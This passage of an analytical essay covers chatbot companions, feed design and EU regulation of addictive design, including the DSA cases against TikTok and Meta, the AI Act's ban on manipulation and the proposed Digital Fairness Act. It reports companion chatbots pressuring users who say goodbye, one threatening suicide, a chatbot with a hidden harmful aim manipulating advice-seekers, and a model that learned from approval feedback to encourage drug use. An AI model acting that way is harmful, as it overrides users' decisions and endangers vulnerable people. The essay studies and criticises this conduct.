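Some chatbot use is surely habitual, such as typing every question into ChatGPT without considering whom else to ask. But the evidence that habit explains people's attachment to companions is thin. Zhao and colleagues' participants reported using AI less after the two weeks ended, but in the usage records that some of them shared, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. By contrast, the payments in *Digital Addiction* produced a lasting drop in recorded social media use.

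*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people paid to talk to Replika for 21 days with people paid to play word games such as Wordle for the same period. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. This makes sense because a new puzzle every morning is the kind of regular cue that habits need. But the study had only 183 participants, and they hadn't sought out a companion themselves.

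Evidence from people who chose to use a companion gives more support to habit as an explanation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI and found that the most intensive users were the most likely to still be using it later. Using it for companionship or confiding in it made no clear difference. We would expect this if habit kept people coming back, though heavy users may simply enjoy the app more.

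Trust and attachment seem to matter more for emotional dependence. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, were more likely to become dependent on it. Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest that attachment matters, because warmth affected how sad people felt about losing the chatbot even though everyone in the study used it on the same schedule.

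Someone who types "I'm going to head off now" to a companion chatbot has already decided to leave, whereas autoplay continues before a viewer has decided anything. A manipulative reply that tries to keep the person talking works against their decision, so it comes closer to overriding their judgement than most of what a feed does. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations in which people had written again after such a reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did so politely. One participant, whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

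Answering when someone speaks to us is close to automatic. We learn to do it over years of dealing with people, and a chatbot can trigger the habit the first time we use one. In this sense, companions exploit low-deliberation behaviour by relying on a habit of politeness that users already have, whereas a feed has to build its habit through repetition.

This affects which remedies are likely to work. A pause before the app opens could interrupt someone who reaches for a companion automatically, but it won't help someone who opens it because they feel responsible for a character's happiness. A warning may help when the problem is misplaced trust. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. When the screen pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives, people's beliefs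 shifted 78% less towards that aim. An ordinary app would have to detect these tactics in a chatbot without such a clearly harmful aim, and its maker would have to want users to see the warnings. Warnings may also do little for people like the woman whose companion threatened suicide, because she already knew what she was talking to.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly started with disclosure and suicide prevention. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Companies must also have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their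 losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires similar reminders for users of all ages.

These reminders don't fit the evidence on attachment and goodbyes very well. Kirk and colleagues' participants still saw their chatbot as more a tool than a friend, yet many became attached to it. A reminder every three hours comes too late to affect a hook that works within two minutes. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, though not specifically in companions.

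In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services. Companion services would have to be easy to leave and stop promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by pressing a button or typing certain words. The draft would also forbid companies to make emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A final version appears to have taken effect in July 2026, and its wording may differ.

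A rule against resisting goodbyes is easier to enforce than a ban on emotional dependence, because an inspector doesn't have to establish what the company intended or how attached its users are. The inspector can say goodbye 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies that try to continue the conversation. The rule would also cover the curiosity hook, which users are unlikely to complain about. It would not cover a companion that lets users leave and then messages them an hour later to say it misses them.

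## The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. They must also consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response. These duties give an inspector less specific things to look for than China's draft rule on goodbyes, which forbids one kind of reply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces both articles against these platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

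The Commission can win by showing that a company overlooked a risk, or did too little about one it knew of. It doesn't have to prove that a platform manipulated anyone or made any particular user ill. This standard resembles Graff's view that a company can wrong its users through negligence, and it lets the Commission avoid most of the dispute over intention.

In 2026, the Commission applied these duties to engagement optimisation in three sets of preliminary findings. Such findings set out the Commission's case so that the company can reply before any decision.

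### "Autopilot mode" on TikTok

The first findings came on 6 February and concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly "rewarding" users with new videos fuels their urge to keep scrolling and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission says research shows this may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control. The non-technical term "autopilot" fairly describes the absorption that some Twitter users reported in the Chirp experiment.

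The Commission thought TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also thought TikTok's safeguards were weak, because the screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and added little friction, and the parental controls required time and skill from parents. It based these views on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, along with published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

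A tool can reduce use even if it is easy to dismiss. Teenagers in the Danish trial could easily wait out the pause, yet they used social media much less. A better test is how much a tool reduces use, which TikTok could measure by giving it to a random group of users. The Commission's announcement includes no such figure.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at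 about $11 billion.

### Facebook and Instagram

The July findings against Meta cover the same four features. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) describes a similar gap in Meta's risk assessment, including a failure to consider autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission, Meta also disregarded available information about how long minors use its apps at night and how optimising formats such as Reels and Stories could lead to excessive use.

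Meta had switched on some time-management tools by default for teenagers, but the Commission found that these were also easy to dismiss and didn't meaningfully reduce use. It was also unimpressed by tips and links to mental health resources on a separate "safety centre" page, which someone scrolling without thinking is unlikely to look for.

The Commission suggests that Meta disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Users could turn them back on, which partly answers the objection that officials shouldn't decide how adults spend their time. The change could still have a large effect, since Netflix viewers watched for much less time per session with autoplay off.

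The Commission also wants effective breaks and a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system, but doesn't say how much less. If Meta lowered the weight on watch time by a tenth, its system would fit that description but still rank most videos in the same order.

Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. The Commission is separately investigating whether Facebook and Instagram draw minors into "rabbit holes" of similar content, which is also the subject of its next case against TikTok.

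### One sad video after another

On 6 November, the Commission turned to how TikTok ranks its main feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said they knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere that directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

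A feed can amplify a small difference in attention. Suppose 5% of the videos in a simplified feed are sad, and a viewer watches those for twice as long as the others. In each new round, the feed matches the share of sad videos to their share of viewing time in the previous round. The odds of getting a sad video then double every round, from 1:19 to 2:19 to 4:19. After five rounds, sad videos make up 63% of the feed, even though the viewer never asked for them.

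The same arithmetic may explain why the Commission found TikTok's remedies ineffective. Officials said refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. In the simplified feed, a refresh returns the share to 5%, but five rounds later it is 63% again. If pressing "not interested" halves the odds once, it sets the process back one round.

Officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". They were concerned about users seeing hundreds or thousands of similar videos in a row. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson listed anxiety, low self-esteem and worsening eating disorders among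 the possible effects.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time, make its controls more accessible and test its recommender system regularly. If TikTok only used viewing time less, that might slow the rise in sad videos without preventing it. If lingering raised the odds of a sad video by 10% a round instead of doubling them, the share of sad videos would be 8% after five rounds but would still reach 63% after about 36. If lingering had no effect, the share would stay at 5%.

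Basing the feed on what users say they want wouldn't solve the problem for everyone, because someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for weight-loss videos. Limiting how many similar videos the feed shows in a row would protect that person better, but it would also frustrate someone who finds comfort in videos about grief.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, but this doesn't address people who never think to use the controls.

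### What TikTok's own assessment measured

TikTok acknowledges much of the problem in its 2025 risk report. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the company accepts that recommendations can narrow what people see, that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" may harm their well-being even when every video follows the rules, and that recommender systems may contribute to extended use.

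The report then gives one set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the category's severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and its overall risk as medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them. Because the ratings cover the whole category, a reader can't tell how likely rabbit holes are or how much the safeguards reduce them.

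TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on potentially troubling themes. The report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok allows. It supports the lower rating by citing removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, so removals are no evidence that it works. Isola also points out that the report measures user controls by how many people adopt them instead of by their effect.

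TikTok may have much better evidence than this. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users could show how much the changes reduced exposure, although Nasca's death alone can't show whether they work. A useful risk assessment would include the result of that comparison.

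### How to recognise compulsive use

Late-night use by minors is a reasonable warning sign, because a teenager loses sleep whether or not the scrolling is compulsive. The number of times people open an app is harder to interpret, because some of the Danish teenagers' many daily visits to social media were surely to answer friends. Neither measure distinguishes people trying to stop from people who have never considered it.

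Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri suggest a broader test in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026). They note that the DSA doesn't define well-being, and propose that regulators look for two things together:

- **Capture of attention**, judged by how long people stay, whether they lose track of time, when they use the service, and how intense the content and their reactions to it are.
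- **Harm** to autonomy, to emotional or mental health, or to participation in social life.

On this view, the Commission doesn't need a clinical diagnosis of addiction. A design that predictably weakens many people's control over their time is a systemic risk even if only a few develop severe symptoms. This standard fits the evidence on self-control better than a medical test would. Baranowska and Malgieri call their proposal a formula, but it has no weights or thresholds, so two regulators could apply it to the same feed and disagree.

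Outsiders can't yet judge how well the Commission has applied its own measures. Independent researchers can't check the evidence, although TikTok can inspect it. The Commission has published summaries of its findings and briefed journalists, but officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't evade them. This is sensible while the tests continue, since a company that recognised a test account could show it a more varied feed.

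Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. This is strong evidence that the feed can create rabbit holes, but weak evidence of how often ordinary users fall into them. Even 20,000 videos would make up only 100 rabbit holes of 200 videos each.

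### Small effects on many people

Someone who loses two minutes a day to autoplay has little reason to complain, let alone sue. If each of a platform's 45 million users loses two minutes, the total is 1.5 million hours a day. A duty to assess risks lets a regulator act on such an effect without waiting for someone to bring a case.

It also assigns the testing to the platform, the only organisation that can easily do it. If the standard deviation of daily use between people is 60 minutes, a simple experiment would need about 14,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute effect. A platform with 45 million users could run it on fewer than one in a thousand of them. With 38 people per group, as in the Netflix study, the same design could reliably detect only effects of about 39 minutes or more.

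An average of two minutes a day may not be enough in law, however, because Article 34 covers "serious" negative consequences for well-being, and two minutes is hardly serious for anyone. But the same average could arise if autoplay added 200 minutes a day for 1% of users and nothing for the rest, in which case 450,000 people would each lose more than three hours a day. The experiment's results therefore need to include how the effect varies between people, which can be a lot, as it was in *Digital Addiction*.

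The legal threshold is lower for minors because Article 34 covers any actual or foreseeable negative effects on their protection, not only serious ones. The Commission therefore has an easier case when it relies on teenagers' use at night than on adults watching a few more videos than they meant to.

A risk-based duty suits such harms well in principle, if companies have to measure them. TikTok's report shows that a company can instead fill in severity ratings and count removed videos. The Commission could require platforms to test their main engagement features on random groups of users and publish the results, including those for the most affected users.

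### Is the law clear enough?

Julian Morgan, in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), argues that the Commission's case against Meta is legally weak. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to have known what the rule required. Articles 34 and 35 don't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay, so Meta can argue that it couldn't have known from them that it had to disable autoplay by default. The Commission could have issued guidelines on this risk under Article 35(3), after a public consultation, but hasn't, though it has issued guidelines under another article on protecting minors.

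The objection is stronger against the remedies than against the complaint about assessment. The DSA's introductory text mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, and Article 34 names recommender systems, so a large platform could foresee that it had to study both. It could less easily foresee which changes would satisfy the Commission. The Commission presents disabling autoplay as an example, so Meta could propose a different change that works equally well.

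Morgan thinks the findings make more sense as an opening offer in a negotiation. They set out specific demands before any court has decided whether the Commission can impose them, and a company may prefer promising changes to spending years in litigation. Under Article 71, the Commission can make such promises binding. But the two sides negotiate mostly in private, so the public may get a modest change without learning what the law requires.

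Dittmer also criticises the reliance on platforms' own reports, which leaves regulators to prove that a company has failed to meet standards that are not clearly defined. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. EU lawmakers are considering more specific rules, including the proposed Digital Fairness Act. The proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that this provision came directly from the TikTok investigation.

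### Decisions and deals

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced neither a final decision nor binding commitments in any of the three cases. The DSA sets no deadlines. In its case against X, the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in about July 2027, on Meta in about December 2027 and on the "For You" feed in about April 2028, and appeals could add years.

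In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts the November findings as the fifth set against TikTok and complains that the company has yet to face far-reaching consequences. According to Ströbele Romero, the Commission told reporters that it wanted a solution more than a fine and that TikTok had been cooperative.

The Commission and a company can reach agreement quickly when the demand is simple. In 2024, the Commission objected that TikTok had launched TikTok Lite's reward scheme, which gave users points for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the scheme a few months later. In December 2025, TikTok settled a case about advertising transparency with binding commitments.

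Meta also reached an agreement with the Commission in November 2026, but on a separate matter. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* covers how users report posts and appeal against moderation decisions. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta will let people report illegal content in two clicks and avoids a fine. Anyone with an account can check that reporting takes two clicks, but to check a promise to make a feed less engagement-oriented, the Commission would need access to the ranking weights or repeated tests of what the feed shows.

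## Manipulation and addictive design in EU legislation

The Digital Services Act requires each platform to assess for itself which risks its design creates and decide what to do about them. Lawmakers who want a more definite rule can ban a kind of influence, such as manipulation, in any form, or specify what companies must do about particular features, such as autoplay. The EU's AI Act already contains a ban on manipulation. In late 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that deal directly with addictive design, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), these are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

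### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It prohibits supplying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
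2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
3. The distortion comes from "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, and it causes them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to someone, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The word "purposefully" appears to excuse a company that trains a network to get clicks without checking how the network gets them. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, also from February 2025, close most of that gap, though they don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated those techniques highly, even if nobody at the company intended it. The Act's introductory text also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. On both points,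 the law is broader than the definition of manipulation as hidden and intended influence.

A company can still argue that its feed is ordinary persuasion, because the guidelines treat personalised recommendations that way when the algorithm is transparent and users have some control over it.

The guidelines draw on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, to interpret material distortion. A minor influence isn't enough, but a regulator can rely on a plausible link between the technique and the behaviour of an average person, without proving what anyone was thinking. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity and duration matter, as do whether people can recover from it and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also add up over time.

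### Where an endless feed fits badly

In the earlier example, an adult opens an app to read a friend's message and watches videos for twenty minutes instead. The software that ranks the videos is an AI system, but autoplay and infinite scroll are not, because a few lines of ordinary code can start the next video. A regulator would therefore have to show that the ranking itself distorted behaviour. The effect of ranking is harder to test than the effect of autoplay, although a company could test it by giving some users a different ranking.

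The condition about informed decisions is harder to meet, because this viewer may not have been making a decision. A regulator could reply that the Act protects the ability to decide, and that a feed without stopping points impairs this ability by giving people no occasion to use it. But the system must also cause the person to take a decision, and it is a stretch to say that someone decided to watch the next video when they had barely noticed the last one. The viewer also does not lack information, since they know that another video will follow and that it is getting late.

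The ban fits some chatbots much better than it fits feeds. The table shows how it applies to a feed, to a companion app that says "one more thing" when a user says goodbye, and to a model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval, which learned to encourage susceptible users to take drugs. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which a company released such a model to real people.

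| Condition | Endless feed | Companion that resists a goodbye | Chatbot that encourages drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | Arguable | Probably | Yes, learned from feedback |
| Material distortion | Plausible | Plausible, since people stayed longer | Yes, if users follow the advice |
| Impaired informed decision | Often no decision to impair | The user had decided to leave | The user is deciding about drugs |
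| Significant harm | Rarely, for one adult | Not from a minute or two | Likely |

The companion meets the condition that the feed fails, because the user has just announced a decision and the reply works against it. However, it does not meet the harm requirement unless this happens every night to someone who needs to sleep. Article 5(1)(a) is therefore most useful to regulators against engagement optimisation when a system has learned to push particular people towards something dangerous.

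Children have more protection under the next paragraph of the Act, Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This prohibition does not require the system to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. One example in the guidelines is a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Critics often make a similar complaint about feeds, but the harm must still be significant for the prohibition to apply.

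### The criticism of the subliminal ban

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, banned only subliminal techniques used to distort behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The Commission gave the example of an inaudible sound played in lorry drivers' cabs to keep them driving for longer than is safe. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who analysed the draft that year, were among those who doubted that such a ban would cover much. Companies that want attention have little use for inaudible sounds, because techniques people can perceive, such as cliffhangers, already work well.

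The final text answers this criticism by extending the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques, including visible ones, and to systems that have a distorting effect without aiming for it. Financial harm now counts too. But the legislators also added the condition about informed decisions, which wasn't in the draft and makes the ban harder to apply to people who aren't deciding anything.

### When carrying on counts as deciding

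The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions and can change any part of it. The proposal would repeal the 2005 directive and move its contents into a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains in its opening memorandum that the directive predates the attention economy.

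The directive protects people when they make a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something or keep it. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's guide, concludes that the directive covers addictive design only in part, because urging people to stay online for longer doesn't directly affect an economic decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance counts scrolling through a feed as a transactional decision, but it isn't binding. Article 3(3) of the proposal would settle the matter. It makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

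This definition is often psychologically inaccurate, since someone who lets the next video play may have decided nothing. It is still useful as a legal rule because a regulator can compare what people did with what they would have done under a different design, without having to identify a moment of deliberation. The Netflix experiment made that kind of comparison. The AI Act has no equivalent definition.

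Article 3(3) makes almost everything a company does relevant, because faster loading and better videos also keep people watching. A regulator still needs a way to tell which influences are unfair. Existing consumer law relies partly on "professional diligence", the standard of care people can reasonably expect from a business. In a policy brief published before the proposal, DSA Observatory (2026) recommended extending this to a "digital professional diligence", which a company would breach by exploiting its users' vulnerabilities or its own advantage over them. This would be flexible, but a judge would have to settle each case on its facts. The Commission chose to add more specific rules.

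### Article 10 and its blacklist

Article 10 is a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by consumer or data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface, including the maker of a companion app with few users.

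An annex lists ten practices that would be unfair in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, adds false claims of low stock and pre-ticked boxes. The advantage of such a list is that an inspector only has to find the practice, not measure its effect on people.

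Most of these tricks work on people while they are making a choice, such as whether to buy a ticket or refuse tracking. A fake notification, such as a red badge that appears when there is nothing new, can instead cue a habit, and a person may open the app before asking whether there is any reason to. Banning fake notifications would remove a false cue, but a truthful notification about something trivial can trigger the same habit.

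It is less clear what Article 10 would do for Alice, whose feed showed her an advertisement for a concert ticket seller just when photos of her friends had made her insecure. The option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment would have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that this rule is missing from Article 12, the article on advertising. Article 12 instead covers advertisements based on profiling when the company knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or when it uses sensitive data such as information about health. Alice would probably have to rely on the general ban and show that timing an advertisement to her mood was manipulative, which the philosophers disagree about.

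The definition of a vulnerable consumer may not help people who scroll out of habit. Article 5(3) would extend it beyond age and disability to any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair someone's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), wants the law to take account of states such as exhaustion and loneliness, which companies can detect and use. Her argument is the better one for habit, because many people scroll longest when they are tired and in bed, which is not a grave misfortune.

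### Article 17 and the off switch

Article 17 covers addictive design, which Stanciuc paraphrases as features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Domínguez de Olazábal describes the test as compulsive or excessive use and gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (rewards for using an app day after day) and certain interactions with AI as examples. According to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese press report based on the draft, the list also includes notifications unrelated to the user's own activity.

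The article therefore combines named features with a test of their effects. Referring to foresight rather than intention makes it easier to enforce, because a company can breach the article without wanting people to lose control of their time. For example, a company that ran an experiment on streaks and found people opening the app at 3 a.m. to save theirs could hardly deny having foreseen that loss of control.

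A company with such a feature would mainly have to let users turn it off. Failing to do so would automatically count as unfair under Article 5(4)(c), so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone had watched too much. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

An off switch suits some of these features better than others. Users can turn off autoplay and still watch every episode of a drama. According to 张, users could also turn off AI features that simulate a human relationship in order to keep them talking, but in a companion app the simulated relationship is the product. A workable version might keep the companion and let users switch off particular behaviour, such as messages that say it misses them. Regulators would then have to decide which of the companion's behaviours are meant to prolong the conversation.

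### Separate rules for children

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission presented in September 2026, is also only a proposal. One provision would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Unlike an autoplay switch, this would affect how platforms rank content. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, also reports plans to bar children under 13 from social media and to require companies to keep their platforms safe for older minors.

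A platform could avoid relying "solely" on engagement by adding one survey question to its formula and giving the answers a tiny weight. In the invented example of videos A and B, the more watched video still ranked first when each viewer's approval counted as 20 seconds of watching. A rule that set a minimum weight would be stronger, but officials would have to choose a number and defend it.

The Digital Fairness Act contains some of its own rules for minors, mostly about spending in games. Offering paid loot boxes, which contain random prizes, to anyone under 18 would be illegal. Virtual currencies would be off by default for minors in products aimed at them or known to be popular with them, and only a parent could approve turning them on. The Commission evidently accepts protective defaults in principle, since it proposes them where children might spend money, but adults at risk of losing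 time would mostly have to find a setting themselves.

### What is an hour worth?

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. Excluding lost time, it estimates that the Act would prevent €88.4 billion of detriment between 2025 and 2035. It also estimates that compliance would cost businesses €678 million a year on an ongoing basis.

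Spread evenly over ten years, the €88.4 billion comes to about €8.8 billion a year. If the two figures are comparable, lost time accounts for the other €5 billion or so, or about €11 a year for each of the EU's 450 million people. How much time this represents depends on the monetary value assigned to an hour, which neither 张 nor Domínguez de Olazábal reports.

| Assumed value of an hour | Time lost per person in a year | Per day |
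|---|---|---|
| €10 | About 1 hour | 11 seconds |
| 50 cents | About 22 hours | 4 minutes |

*Digital Addiction* used people's own choices to estimate an average loss of about fifty cents per unwanted hour. An hour of someone's work might be worth closer to ten euros, so an assessment that used wages would make the benefit of removing autoplay look much larger. But an hour of scrolling that someone half enjoyed is surely worth less than an hour's wages. Time saved on one app may also go to another, as about half of it did in the paper's experiment.

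According to official figures cited by Kitson, consumers now lose €10.3 billion a year to problematic digital practices. If this covers the same practices as the €8.8 billion, the Commission expects to prevent more than three-quarters of the loss. That seems optimistic even for subscription traps and hidden fees, and even more so for features that people would have to turn off themselves.

Even if lost time is given no value, the estimated benefits of the whole proposal are about 13 times the cost of compliance. But the total combines autoplay with fake stock warnings and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, and some of the lost time may be spent trying to cancel subscriptions. Autoplay mostly takes people's time rather than their money, so the case for Article 17 depends on the valuation of time, which is the least certain part of the estimate. The cost of compliance also excludes the advertising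 revenue that companies would lose if people watched less.

### Is there such a thing as addictive design?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that the Commission has made up a category. In a statement on the proposal, ITIF (2026) says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction because none exists. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use leaves open whether books and television are addictive too.

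The clinical point is largely correct, but it matters less than it appears to because Article 17 doesn't require a diagnosis. People can also lose control of their time without having a disorder, as the dispute over whether to call heavy use a habit or an addiction has shown. The relevant evidence is on whether removing a feature changes how long people use a service and whether they prefer the result. That evidence is reasonably good for autoplay but thin for infinite scroll. The Commission would have had a stronger case if it had chosen a less medical name.

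The comparison with books is harder to dismiss, because a good thriller is also written to keep people up at night. The law could distinguish between what makes a story gripping and how the next one is delivered. Removing a cliffhanger means rewriting the book, whereas a streaming service can turn off autoplay without changing the script. Article 17 would then cover delivery, and most of what makes books and films absorbing would fall outside it. Content and delivery are harder to separate in interactions with AI companions.

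ITIF is also right that "excessive" needs a standard. Two hours of video a day may be too much for one person but fine for another. A regulator could measure how much longer people stay than they would choose in advance, but this wouldn't work for people who never plan how long to stay. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) suggests presuming a design unfair if it removes cues to disengage, such as the end of a page, or uses emotional profiling. An inspector could apply this test by looking at the app. The company could presumably still argue that its design was fair, but it would have to produce the evidence.

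### Objections to the drafting

The consumer-law scholars Sibony and colleagues support much of the proposal but call its title a misnomer, since the law would govern unfair practices in ordinary shops as well as online. Their objection is partly about tidiness, but it becomes more serious where the text gives the Commission power to update the law.

Under Articles 10 and 17, the Commission could extend the rules through delegated acts, which it adopts itself without the full legislative process. This would let it add new kinds of addictive design much faster than legislators could. Sibony and colleagues want the power to cover the whole blacklist of unfair practices, including offline ones. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises the concern that the power may already be too broad, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a company could argue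 that banning a practice in all circumstances is essential.

The power to update the list seems worth having for addictive features, whatever its proper limits. If only Parliament and the Council could change the list, it might fall years behind the apps. An inspector looking for autoplay, for example, would not think to check for a companion app that says it has one more thing to tell the user.

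Domínguez de Olazábal worries instead that the articles might weaken one another. Some features covered by Article 17 could already be illegal as manipulative interfaces under Article 10. A company that provides the switch Article 17 requires might argue that users who left the feature on have accepted it. Companies could make the same argument under the AI Act, because the guidelines count user controls in a recommender's favour. Parliament could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that compliance with Article 17 is no defence under Article 10.

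### Who would use the switch?

An off switch can work well for people who know that they have a problem, even if they often act without deliberation. Someone twenty minutes into a session they never chose won't open the settings menu, but they can turn autoplay off at a calmer time, and that choice will apply to every later session. *Digital Addiction* found that most people who could set time limits did so.

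How a company offers the switch greatly affects whether people use it. Those participants had a survey that encouraged them to think about their ideal use, but hardly anyone used Meta's setting for hiding like counts when they had to find it themselves. A company that doesn't want people to use a switch is unlikely to encourage them as the researchers did. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls that annoy people until someone proposes weakening the law in the name of simplification. Article 29 of the proposal bans interface designs that undermine compliance, which should deal with the worst settings menus, but users can still fail to notice a clear switch.

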